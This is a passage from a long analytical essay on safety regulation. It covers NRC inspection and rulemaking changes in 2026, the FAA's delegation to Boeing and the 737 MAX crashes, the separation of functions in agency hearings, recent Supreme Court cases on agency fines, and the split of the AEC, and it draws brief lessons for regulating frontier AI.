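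It is too early to tell who is right. The new inspection program took effect on July 1, 2026, and the NRC plans to assess it by December 2028. The commissioners kept the option of restoring inspections if safety declines significantly (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Doing so quickly may be hard, because the agency lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, and it is training inspectors to help with licensing. Crowell recalled that investigators of Three Mile Island had blamed the NRC for concentrating on new plants and neglecting those already running.

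The NRC has run mock attacks on every plant to test its guards, but after 2028 plants will stage these exercises themselves while the NRC watches. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the replacement a "dog-and-pony show" (Bangor Daily News, 2026). The NRC says that security is already strong and that it will still oversee the exercises.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

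The FAA goes much further. Under delegated certification, it lets a manufacturer's own employees carry out checks on its behalf. They know the design well, and the FAA could not easily replace them. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit of about 1,500 employees that did this work.

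Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The first version worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

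This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the more powerful version of MCAS. FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups, so nobody there could judge the system as a whole.

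Investigators for the House transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees delegated to work on the FAA's behalf knew of the test, and the investigators found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported potential undue pressure. These employees are supposed to act for the FAA but depend on Boeing for pay and promotion.

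Inspectors who understand a hazard also need managers who will back them. The House investigators found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing when the agency's own specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day. The FAA waited until March 13, after most other major regulators had acted, and then kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. Like the NRC at Davis-Besse, the FAA could have stopped operation sooner but wanted stronger evidence first.

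Congress tightened delegation in December 2020 but did not end it. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit where these employees work had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against them.

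The FAA also took back some checks on finished aircraft. From 2019 its own inspectors issued the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, instead of Boeing's employees. In September 2025 the FAA began returning part of this work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

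## Rulemaking: turning experience into general requirements

An inspector's finding binds only the plant inspected. If a board wants every operator to act on the same lesson, it has to write a rule.

### How a rule becomes law

An American agency can make binding rules only if Congress has given it that power. For decades the Council on Environmental Quality, part of the White House, issued rules on how agencies must study the environmental effects of their decisions. In 2025 a federal court in North Dakota held that the council had no power to make rules, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026), and that April the council rescinded its rules. The NRC has clearer authority because the Atomic Energy Act expressly lets it issue, amend and rescind rules.

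The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most agencies to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, and explain the final rule. In April 2026, for example, the NRC proposed an easier route to a license for reactor designs that the Energy Department or the military had already tested. It took comments for about a month and received 136 distinct submissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The Heritage Foundation and two reactor developers supported the change. FedScoop reports that opponents, including two state energy agencies, feared that the change would weaken standards and that the military might keep test data classified.

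The agency must respond to the important comments, but the number for or against a proposal does not decide the outcome. In October the NRC issued the final rule with a new subsection confirming that safety standards had not changed. Applicants must also explain how the commercial plant's design, site and hazards differ from those in the earlier review.

Since February 2025 the NRC has also had to send its significant rules to the White House for review. By early July 2026, two of its proposals, on medical licenses and on packages for radioactive material, had each been under review there for about two months, according to a tracker from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that favors advanced reactors.

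An agency that expects no serious objections to a rule can save time by publishing it as a direct final rule, which takes effect unless significant objections arrive. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) describes how the NRC used one to put conditional expiry dates on some of its regulations. The agency withdrew part of that rule and separately handled a section on whether new reactors could withstand an airliner crash. Rules about an agency's own procedures need no comment period. The NRC relied on this exemption in November 2025, although Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* notes that one change, to how the NRC decides whether to keep company documents confidential, seemed to affect the public.

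Opponents of a final rule can ask a court to overturn it. The court checks whether the agency had the power to issue the rule, followed the required steps and gave sensible reasons. An agency must also give reasons for loosening a rule. In 1981 the federal auto safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because manufacturers planned to use belts that people could easily detach. In 1983 the Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

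### What to build, or what result to reach

A prescriptive rule tells a company what to build or do, while a performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method open.

After the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, the NRC wrote a prescriptive rule to stop one fire from disabling both a safety system and its backup. Owners of older plants could separate the two systems' cables with a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours, or keep the cables more than 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable between them and with fire detectors and sprinklers. An inspector could check the distance with a tape measure. But 20 feet may be more than necessary in a large room with little to burn, and too little where hot gas collects under a low ceiling. Many older plants had no space to move their cables, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Each needed its own analysis, which used up much of the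 time that a simple rule should have saved. In 2004 the NRC let owners analyze their plants' actual fire risks instead.

The FAA's limit on catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours, is performance-based. It lets manufacturers use technology that the FAA never imagined when it wrote the rule, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the safety analysis. Boeing rated a false activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software as less than catastrophic, partly because it overestimated how quickly pilots would respond. That rating let the design depend on a single sensor. The FAA also expects designers to prevent any single failure from causing a catastrophe, but this safeguard depended on the same rating.

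Some requirements state only a general aim. American nuclear rules have long required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". This can lead a good operator to keep doses well below the legal limit, but it leaves inspectors and operators to argue over what is reasonable. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, points out that the NRC dropped the phrase from Part 53, its new licensing framework, between the draft and the final version. Owners must instead run a program to control and monitor radioactive releases, and the NRC said its general radiation rules were enough to cover the rest.

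*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with such broad principles for frontier AI, closely oversee how developers apply them, and probably move toward specific rules later. It assumes that many safety practices are still too new to fix in law, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The 737 MAX gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because key FAA engineers did not know enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's analysis. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the paper's further recommendation to build up regulators' expertise urgently.

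### New requirements for old plants

Investors in a reactor may need decades to recover their money, and a new safety requirement can change the cost of a plant they have already paid for. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered so many changes that owners complained they could not plan. But a regulator that never changed the requirements for existing plants could apply what it learned only to future ones.

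The NRC's backfit rule limits when the agency can impose new or changed requirements ("backfits") on a plant it has already approved. The NRC must normally show first that the change would increase safety substantially and that the gain justifies the cost. Cost does not matter if the plant is breaking existing requirements, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version in 1987 because it was unclear about when the NRC could consider cost, and upheld a corrected version in 1989.

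Suppose a modification would lower the yearly chance of a large radioactive release by one in 100,000 at a plant with 20 years left to run. The release would expose the public to 2 million person-rem (one person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person). On average, the modification would prevent 400 person-rem of exposure, worth about $2 million at the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem. If the release would also do $50 billion of damage, the modification would save another $10 million on average, for a total benefit of about $12 million. Leaving aside discounting, the NRC could require the modification if it cost $5 million but not if it cost $15 million. If the true reduction in risk were twice the estimate, the NRC could require the $15 million modification too. Estimates of rare accidents are so uncertain that errors this large are quite possible.

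The NRC faced such a choice after the Fukushima accident. Its staff proposed filters for the emergency vents of similar American reactors, at about $15 million each. The estimated costs and benefits alone did not justify the filters, but the staff argued that an extra layer of protection was worth having because the estimates were so uncertain. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents without filters, and in 2015 they dropped work on a possible filter rule.

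Britain places more weight on learning. A nuclear operator there must review each plant against modern standards about every ten years and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. This exposes investors to more uncertainty, although they know in advance when the reviews will come.

### Deciding by rule or by case

A board can also make policy by deciding individual cases and following its own precedents. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court left the choice between rules and case-by-case decisions largely to the agency, because an agency may face a problem it did not foresee or does not yet understand well enough to cover with a rule.

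Deciding a case is usually the quicker way to deal with one company, and it gives the board real facts to consider. But the company may learn what the standard was only after breaking it, and its competitors have had no chance to argue for a different one. Later applicants have to work out the policy from many past decisions. A rule gives everyone notice and a chance to object, and it applies to all of them from the same date. But it takes longer to write, and a mistake in it affects every plant. Case-by-case decisions become slow when the same question keeps coming back, which is why the AEC moved its dispute over emergency cooling into one national hearing.

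Boards can issue orders first and turn them into a general rule later. In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the NRC ordered the owners of operating reactors to have portable equipment that could cool the fuel if a plant lost power. It finished putting these requirements into a general rule in 2019. If it had waited for the rule, plants could have gone seven more years without having to add the equipment.

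### Vermont Yankee and Loper Bright

In the early 1970s the AEC wanted to stop arguing about nuclear waste at every reactor hearing, so it proposed a rule that assigned fixed values to the environmental effects of producing fuel and handling waste. At a hearing in 1973, environmental groups could make statements but could not cross-examine the AEC's experts. The AEC's main evidence on waste was a statement of about twenty pages by one of its officials. An appeals court overturned the waste part of the rule in 1976 because it thought the AEC's procedures were inadequate for testing the evidence.

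In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It held that courts generally cannot make an agency follow more procedures than Congress or the agency itself has required. Otherwise, agencies would not know in advance which procedures a court might demand and, to be safe, would hold something close to a trial for every rule. The decision made rulemaking faster and more predictable. It also left agencies largely free to decide whether to allow cross-examination, which was how the public had learned of the AEC staff's doubts about emergency cooling.

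In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice, dating from 1984, of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats, when the statute was unclear about who should pay. The Court left past decisions based on the old approach in place, and accepted that Congress can still give an agency discretion within limits.

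Agencies have both won and lost since then. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules. Earlier courts had deferred to the commission on the same question, even as it changed its position. Two months later the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on gun-making kits, based on its own reading of the statute.

Judges still give agencies considerable latitude on technical questions. In July 2026 an appeals court accepted the NRC's decision not to spend more resources on how climate change might contribute to severe accidents, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. A rule on how thick a pipe must be is therefore fairly safe from a challenge under *Loper Bright*. An agency is more vulnerable when the dispute is over what the statute covers. Texas, Utah and the developer Last Energy brought such a dispute in December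 2024, when they sued the NRC, arguing that some very small reactors don't need its license.

### The 18-month rewrite

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise all its regulations, with proposed rules due within nine months and final rules within 18 months, by November 23, 2026. In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

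They missed the deadline for the most important rules. The table draws on Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, and on later announcements. It leaves out some narrower rules, such as those on exports.

| Subject of the rule | Opened for comment | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selected procedures | No comment period | November 26, 2025 |
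| Expiry dates for some regulations | December 3, 2025 | January 8, 2026 (partly withdrawn) |
| Freedom of information requests | None listed | March 6, 2026 |
| Airliner crashes | December 3, 2025 | April 8, 2026 |
| Mandatory licensing hearings | None listed | April 15, 2026 |
| Fees | March 12, 2026 | June 16, 2026 |
| Designs already tested by other agencies | April 2, 2026 | October 2026 |
| Contested licensing hearings | March 3, 2026 | November 3, 2026 |
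| Safety advisory committee | November 17, 2026 | Direct final rule; takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |
| Security | June 26, 2026 | Not issued; NRC plans January 2027 |
| Microreactors (very small, factory-built plants) | May 1, 2026 | Not issued; NRC plans January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | July 7, 2026 | Not issued; NRC plans February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | July 15, 2026 | Not issued; NRC plans February 2027 |
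| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | July 16, 2026 | Not issued; NRC plans February 2027 |

Most of the finished rules deal with procedure and fees. The rule on tested designs was the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The NRC dropped some of its own proposals for contested hearings, including limits on representation by nonlawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). On the day of the deadline, the NRC also published voluntary guidance for applicants with tested designs.

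In December 2025 the NRC planned to propose its environmental rule in January 2026 and finish it in June, but it did not publish the proposal until July. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

Even the late rules are moving quickly by ordinary standards. The NRC proposed a fairly routine change to its environmental reviews in July 2024, and it took effect 21 months later, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. The reactor licensing proposal is much larger, at 553 pages, and combines 17 sets of changes, including alternatives to prescriptive requirements, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC gave the public 46 days to comment on it and plans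 to finish about six months after that. For part of July, at least six of the NRC's major proposals were open for comment at once. A utility can hire specialists to read them all, but a citizens' group with one engineer would have had to choose which ones to review.

The rewrite could also make it harder for outside experts to start a new rule. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could recommend a rulemaking and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the November rule removes this power and the committee's triennial review of the NRC's safety research. The commissioners can still ask the committee for a study, but they would first have to suspect a problem.

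Some of these changes may be harder to reverse than they were to make. The NRC can generally offer owners a looser option without passing the backfit test, because nobody has to take the option. If experience later shows that the option is unsafe, taking it away from plants that rely on it would normally count as a backfit.

Congress added another obstacle in December 2026 with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It generally bars federal agencies from revoking or materially changing permits for fully approved projects, according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*. It makes exceptions for urgent dangers revealed by new information and for actions under existing laws or regulations. If the act applies to reactor licenses, the second exception would probably let the NRC keep ordering backfits, but if sued, the agency would have to prove that the exception applied.

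## Adjudication, and keeping judges apart from investigators

A rule applies to every operator, but someone has to decide whether a particular company has followed it. In a combined-powers board, that official works for the agency that investigated the company. People who have spent months building a case tend to read new evidence as supporting it. They may also privately share suspicions with the colleague who will decide the case, which leaves the company no chance to respond to them. The problem was plainest with the steamboat inspectors of 1852, because the same two people investigated an accident and judged the pilots, who could then appeal to the supervising inspector.

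### The 1946 rule and its exemption for new licenses

Modern agencies combine several safeguards. When the invented chlorine plant contests its fine, the engineers who found the jammed valve may testify at the hearing, but neither they nor the company's lawyers may discuss the case privately with the official who will decide it. The official must base the decision on the evidence in a written record and give reasons. The loser can appeal to the heads of the agency and then to a court. Courts usually ask only whether the evidence could reasonably support a finding of fact, so a mistaken finding can survive the appeal.

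The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a separation of functions in formal hearings. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or lawyer in the open proceeding. The official who runs the hearing may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. But the Act exempts the agency's heads from the separation, so commissioners can approve a charge and later rule on it.

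The Act also exempts applications for initial licenses. Nobody is accused of wrongdoing in these cases, and the decision makers may need help from the engineers who know the design best. This is a large exemption for a safety regulator, because the first license is often its most important decision. Under the Act, a commissioner could privately consult the engineers who had recommended approving a reactor.

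The AEC copied the exemption into its rules in February 1956 but declined to use it in the first reactor case that an outsider opposed. That December, the AEC set up a "separated staff" to argue for the license at the hearing, according to NRC's *A Study of the Separation of Functions and Ex Parte Rules* (1980). These employees could advise the commissioners only through briefs and other statements on the record. The rest of the staff could still advise the commissioners privately, but could not discuss with the separated staff what position to take. A government reform commission had recently urged Congress to abolish the exemption. The AEC's general counsel had warned that abolishing it would seriously hamper the agency's ability to make policy through licensing.

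The NRC later kept its commissioners apart from the staff more strictly than the Act required. After Three Mile Island, two official inquiries blamed these rules for cutting commissioners off from the staff who knew most about safety. The NRC study argued that the rules had probably caused few, if any, of the specific failures one inquiry listed. For example, commissioners had not known the results of some accident investigations, but no separation rule stopped staff from telling them about investigations unconnected with a license hearing. The NRC was defending itself, but the example is a good one. The study also acknowledged that the rules might have discouraged staff from talking to commissioners even when it was legal.

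### *Withrow v. Larkin*

The Constitution requires much less separation than the 1946 Act. Wisconsin's Medical Examining Board, whose members were practicing doctors, investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. In 1973 the board held a closed investigative hearing, then scheduled a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his license on charges that included practicing under another name and splitting fees. A federal court stopped the second hearing because the board would be judging its own charges.

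In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It presumed that officials are honest and held that combining investigation and judgment does not by itself deny anyone a fair hearing, so a challenger has to show a real risk of bias. The Court compared the board to a judge who approves an arrest warrant and later presides over the trial. The judge can do both because finding enough evidence to go ahead is different from finding guilt.

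Some combinations still fail this test. Two years earlier, the Court had disqualified Alabama's optometry board because its members, all in private practice, stood to gain patients by driving out optometrists who worked for a chain. In 2016 it held that a judge could not hear a death-row prisoner's appeal because, as a prosecutor, the judge had personally approved seeking the death penalty in that case. So the Constitution mainly excludes judges who have a financial stake in a case or would be reviewing their own earlier decision. A legislature that wants a stricter separation in a new board has to write it into the statute.

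### The Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards

In 1962 Congress allowed the AEC to replace its single hearing examiner with panels of three, called Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards. One member must know how to run a hearing, and the other two usually have technical training, so a typical panel has a lawyer, a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. The members work for the NRC, but the staff who review applications do not supervise them. One of these boards refused the Byron plant a license in 1984.

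The Atomic Energy Act offers a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected". The NRC normally accepts that people who live within about 50 miles of a reactor have such an interest in cases about it. Groups can join through a member who qualifies.

An opponent also needs at least one admissible *contention*, a specific claim that something in the application is wrong or missing. For example, a neighbor could argue that the company's flood study ignored an upstream dam, citing the relevant pages of the application and a hydrologist's opinion. A general claim that the reactor is dangerous isn't enough. The issue must also matter to the licensing decision. The neighbor normally can't argue that the NRC's flood rule is too weak, because a hearing board has to accept the agency's rules. This avoids much repeated argument over the same rules, but makes a mistaken rule hard to challenge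 at the plant where it does harm.

Once the hearing board admits a contention, the company, the opponent and usually the NRC staff submit evidence. Since 2004 most hearings have relied mainly on written statements. The board's members question the witnesses, and the parties can cross-examine them only if the board thinks it necessary. A board has two technical members, so it can ask better questions than most courts, but an opponent may ask questions that the agency would rather avoid, as in the emergency cooling hearing.

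### Moving the mandatory hearing to the start

Every new reactor needs a hearing, even if no one opposes it. This requirement dates from 1957, when the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that hearing boards at first examined a wide range of issues, and some cases lasted years. More recently, the commissioners had held many of these hearings themselves at the end of the review, to check whether the staff had done its work properly, and the public could not take part.

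In June 2026 the NRC moved the mandatory hearing to about 30 days after staff accept an application, and put the staff in charge of it. The hearing is now a public meeting near the proposed site. It lasts up to three hours, and speakers get five minutes each, so about 36 people can speak. People can also send written comments for two weeks afterward. To allow this format, the NRC had earlier removed a list of environmental findings that the official presiding over the hearing had to make. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) argues that no statute requires those findings.

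The case for the change is that people can speak while their questions might still affect the review. The NRC traced this aim to a 1957 congressional study that favored letting the public give its views early without having to fight a contested case, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026). Local people may well know something useful about a site, such as which road floods.

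Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) objects that the hearing now takes place before there is a safety review to examine, needs no commissioner and produces no findings. The watchdog group is right that the NRC has removed a check. Under the old process, someone other than the reviewers had to read and question their conclusions, and a meeting held more than a year earlier can't replace that. But the commissioners had already weakened the check when they simplified it in 2024. Bills now before Congress would abolish the mandatory hearing.

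### Shortening contested hearings

The NRC changed contested hearings by a separate rule, which applies to cases it announces from December 3, 2026. Before, the hearing on the evidence generally waited until staff had finished their review, so a long hearing could directly delay the license. Under the new rule, it starts as soon as practicable after the hearing board admits a contention.

The rule sorts cases into three tracks by complexity. The NRC expects to finish the two slower tracks in about 11 to 13.5 months and the fastest in under six, according to National Law Review. The rule did not change who may take part or raise the basic standard for admitting a contention, but opponents must now identify the legal requirement at issue and say whether the application omits something or handles it badly. If the company in the flood example adds a study of the dam, the neighbor's claim that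 the study is missing ends, and the neighbor has to file a new claim to challenge the study itself. The NRC dropped a proposal to make both sides argue the merits before the board decided whether to hear a contention.

Delay was a problem in contested licensing hearings. The NRC's proposed rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), acknowledges that even the old target dates added up to more than the 18 months the president had ordered, and that some cases ran far past those dates. The agency had often granted extensions simply because an application was complex or lawyers were busy with other cases. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) adds that some long disputes had little to do with safety. The NRC estimated that its proposal would save everyone involved a total of $51.7 million over five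 years. That is small compared with the price of one reactor, so the case for the rule depends mostly on saving time.

The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, as saying that the contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent". He expects it to end no later than the staff's review. On an 18-month schedule, it could end several months before the staff publish their safety evaluation. The early finish disadvantages opponents less than it might seem, because on safety a contested hearing tests the company's application, not the staff's review of it. But the staff's analysis is often the best guide to an application's weaknesses, and the staff may have to testify before they have finished it.

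Opponents can still raise a new issue when the evaluation appears, but after a date fixed in advance they must meet the test for reopening a closed record. That generally means showing that the issue is significant and would probably change the result. They may also have fewer documents, because the rule ends the staff's duty to compile a hearing file and confirms the common practice of letting participants withhold nonpublic drafts and some internal messages. Opponents looking for memos like those that revealed the AEC's internal dissent in 1972 would probably have to use the Freedom of Information Act again, and a request could easily take longer than the hearing.

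Opponents who lose can appeal to the commissioners. But the hearing board's decision normally takes effect at once, so a company may start building before the appeal is over.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The SEC held its own hearing and fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that they were entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves that right in "Suits at common law" worth more than $20.

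The majority reasoned that a fine meant to punish is the kind of remedy courts of law have traditionally imposed, and that the SEC's fraud charge closely resembled the old common-law claim of fraud. It recognized an exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may let an agency decide, but did not define them. It also left standing *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that had let a federal agency impose fines for workplace safety violations, reasoning that the workplace rules resembled a detailed building code and had no common-law ancestor. A safety regulator's rules are often similar. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the decision could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines.

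The Court allowed one way around the problem in *FCC v. AT&T*, decided 8–1 on June 4, 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that these orders survived because they bind nobody until a court enforces them. The FCC can't collect the money itself. A company that ignores the order owes no interest and faces no further penalty, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury. Justice Thomas agreed with this reasoning and dissented only because he thought the carriers, which had paid believing they had to, should get their money back.

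Yale Journal on Regulation's *After FCC v. AT&T* (2026) argues that the decision deprives *Jarkesy* of much of its force, because an agency can still announce that a company is liable for $57 million and its findings may influence the later trial. The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026) calls the decision narrow because few statutes provide for a completely new trial. The second reading seems more accurate for existing regulators. The Atomic Energy Act, for instance, leaves it to the attorney general to sue for an unpaid NRC fine but doesn't expressly give the company a new trial on the facts. If Congress created a new board, it could copy the FCC's arrangement.

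Appeals courts disagree about which fines require a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) describes one appeals court's decision to let the FAA itself impose fines for violating rules on carrying hazardous materials by air, because those rules were as technical as the ones in *Atlas Roofing*. Another appeals court held that the health department could not use its own proceedings to fine a shop for selling unauthorized vapes, partly because people had long been able to sue over the sale of bad food and wine. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about penalties against a farm that broke its promises to foreign workers, and may clarify which penalties require a jury.

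In March 2026 the court that later ruled for the vape shop limited an agency's power to issue an order that was not a fine. It held that the Federal Trade Commission could not use its own proceedings to order the software company Intuit to stop deceptive advertising, because the charge resembled fraud. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

### What a new board could still decide

The table applies these decisions to a new American safety board. None of the appeals decisions the Congressional Research Service reviewed was about suspending a license, so the entries on suspension are inferences.

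| Decision | Could the board make it alone? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or refuse a license | Yes, subject to court review | Little, because refusing permission is not a fine |
| Attach conditions to a license | Yes | Whether a particular condition goes beyond the statute |
| Suspend a license in an emergency | Very probably | How soon a hearing must follow |
| Suspend or revoke a license for a violation | Probably, after notice and a hearing | Whether courts will extend the *Intuit* reasoning to licenses |
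| Impose a binding fine for breaking a detailed technical rule | Probably, in most courts | What counts as a public right |
| Impose a binding fine for carelessness or deception | Probably not | How close the charge must be to an old common-law claim |
| Issue a penalty order that binds nobody | Yes, but only a court can make the company pay | How much the order influences the jury |

How Congress and the board write their requirements therefore affects who can enforce them. A rule that orders a valve test every six months resembles a building code, while a duty to take reasonable care resembles negligence law. In the AT&T case, a lower court had treated the FCC's charge as a form of negligence. The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI would be more open to this objection than detailed rules, at least where the penalty is a fine.

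Sending fines to court also makes them weaker deterrents. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $600,000 to stop the chlorine company from skipping valve tests. Suppose the company never pays voluntarily, and the Justice Department sues over only half of the unpaid fines and wins 80% of those cases. The fine would then have to exceed $1.5 million. Congress could let the board's own lawyers bring these cases, so that the board would not depend on the department's priorities.

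If a board suspended the license of any company that refused to pay a fine, it would probably undo the arrangement that the Supreme Court approved, because companies could no longer ignore the order without penalty. The board could more safely hold a separate hearing on the violation itself and restrict the license on the evidence presented there. At the chlorine plant, the board could keep the limit of 100 tonnes in place until the company had replaced the valves, whether or not it paid the fine.

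## Independence from industry, from promotion and from the president

Separating an agency's judges from its investigators protects companies from officials who have already made up their minds, but it does not protect the public if the whole agency would rather not find a problem. That can happen when the law also requires the agency to promote the industry, when the industry wins over its officials, or when a president who can dismiss its leaders wants a particular answer.

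### The AEC's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the AEC a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. Walker explains that promotion felt more urgent because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build power reactors first, and members of Congress threatened to make the AEC build its own if private companies were too slow. Safety questions were mostly matters of judgment, and officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve them than that anyone would build reactors.

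In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. In June, while the staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, tried to convince a skeptical congressman that industry was making progress by telling him that he had been invited to the groundbreaking on August 8 and intended to go.

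The AEC granted the permit on August 2, by three votes to one, and added the word "conditional" to it. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important program. The AEC also refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the experts' report. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though very little radioactivity escaped. The designers had added the plate late, as a safety measure, so the accident does not prove the experts right.

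Congress considered creating a separate regulator in 1957. Its staff advised against one, mainly because they thought few qualified people would want to work for an agency that only regulated. Senator Clinton Anderson instead proposed to give the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, publish its reports on license applications, and require a public hearing for every reactor. The AEC disliked these proposals, but Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which backed reactor owners' accident insurance with $500 million of government money. The changes made the AEC's conflict of interest harder to hide but did not remove it.

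Until 1961, regulators at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) answered to a general manager who also ran its promotional programs. That year the AEC appointed a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners, and in 1963 it moved the regulators to separate offices in another town. But the same five commissioners still led both the regulatory and promotional sides and divided the money between them. From 1965 to 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. The AEC also moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to developing breeder reactors, over the objections of the staff and the advisory committee.

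James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the AEC in 1971, told an industry audience that the agency's role was now mainly that of "a referee serving the public interest". Congress went further and split the agency. According to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025), President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened on January 19, 1975. Critics had compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo.

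The split gave the NRC one job, so outsiders could judge it by how well it did that job. Attitudes changed more slowly because most of the NRC's first employees came from the AEC. In 1979, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

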